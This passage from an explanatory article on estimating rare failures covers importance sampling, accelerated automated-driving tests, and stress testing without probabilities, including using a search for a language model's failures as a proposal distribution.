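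Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however the method groups the responses. Bad grouping only makes it more variable. A tester can also reuse the same responses if the definition of failure changes, whereas a proposal designed for the old definition may undersample the new failures. But someone who runs the method once may still get a poor estimate, because most estimates will be zero if nothing early in a response predicts the failure.

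### Accelerated driving tests

Driving simulators can apply importance sampling to traffic. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues described such a system in *Nature*. They started from a model of ordinary traffic based on recorded driving, and trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to reveal a weakness. They then weighted each crash according to how likely those manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic.

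Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined up the critical ones to overcome the "curse of rarity" in training these vehicles. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks in simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. At that speed, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles for measuring a fleet's death rate would shrink to between 88,000 and 8.8 million miles, although Feng and colleagues measured crashes, not deaths.

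The estimate is only as good as the model of ordinary traffic. If nobody in that model rests a hand on a stop sign, the simulation will never test that situation, and the estimated crash rate will leave out any crashes it causes.

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre and one of the experiment's sites, later proposed a two-part safety assessment for automated cars. One part estimates performance in simulated ordinary traffic. The other checks basic skills in set situations, like a driving-licence test, and doesn't estimate how often those situations occur.

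### Stress tests without probabilities

Some researchers think machine learning relies too heavily on estimated error rates. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual test score weights all cases, contexts and errors equally. Misclassifying a can on the road lowers a self-driving car's score as much as misclassifying a pedestrian. A stop-sign detector gets the same score whether or not a cyclist is crossing when it fails.

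They recommend borrowing from software engineering, where testers write tests for conditions that could cause trouble. Developers would choose corner cases based on their consequences, rate the severity of each failure, check how failures affect different groups of people, and test the model together with the other components it will work with. They would also publish which tests they ran and which ones the model failed. The paper reports no experiments. A follow-up, *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), adds that evaluations often cover only a narrow range of predictive behaviours, taken out of context.

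A single failure in a stress test can prove that a fault exists, and it gives developers a case to study. A stress test can also confirm that a repair works in the tested situation. None of this requires knowing how common the situation will be, which is useful when nobody can predict that, as with attackers who adapt to the system. If a failure would be catastrophic and is easy to fix, its exact frequency hardly matters.

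A stress test can't give the failure rate in use. Suppose a car fails in 10 of 100 scenarios with a can on the road and in 1 of 100 with a half-hidden pedestrian. It makes sense to fix the second fault first because it is more severe. But the overall failure rate of 5.5 percent applies only to the test, because the testers chose how many scenarios of each kind to include. For the same reason, if the car passed all n scenarios, the usual 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n would not apply to its failure rate in use.

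The same results can yield an estimate if the tester knows how often the situation arises. If a half-hidden pedestrian appears once every 10,000 miles, and the test scenarios are typical of such encounters, the car fails in this way about once every million miles. Wu and Hilton make a similar point that a deliberate search for a language model's failures can supply the proposal distribution for importance sampling, as long as the tester can compute the weights. If nobody knows how often a situation arises, the search can still find the fault, but the tester can't compute the weights needed to estimate how often it occurs.
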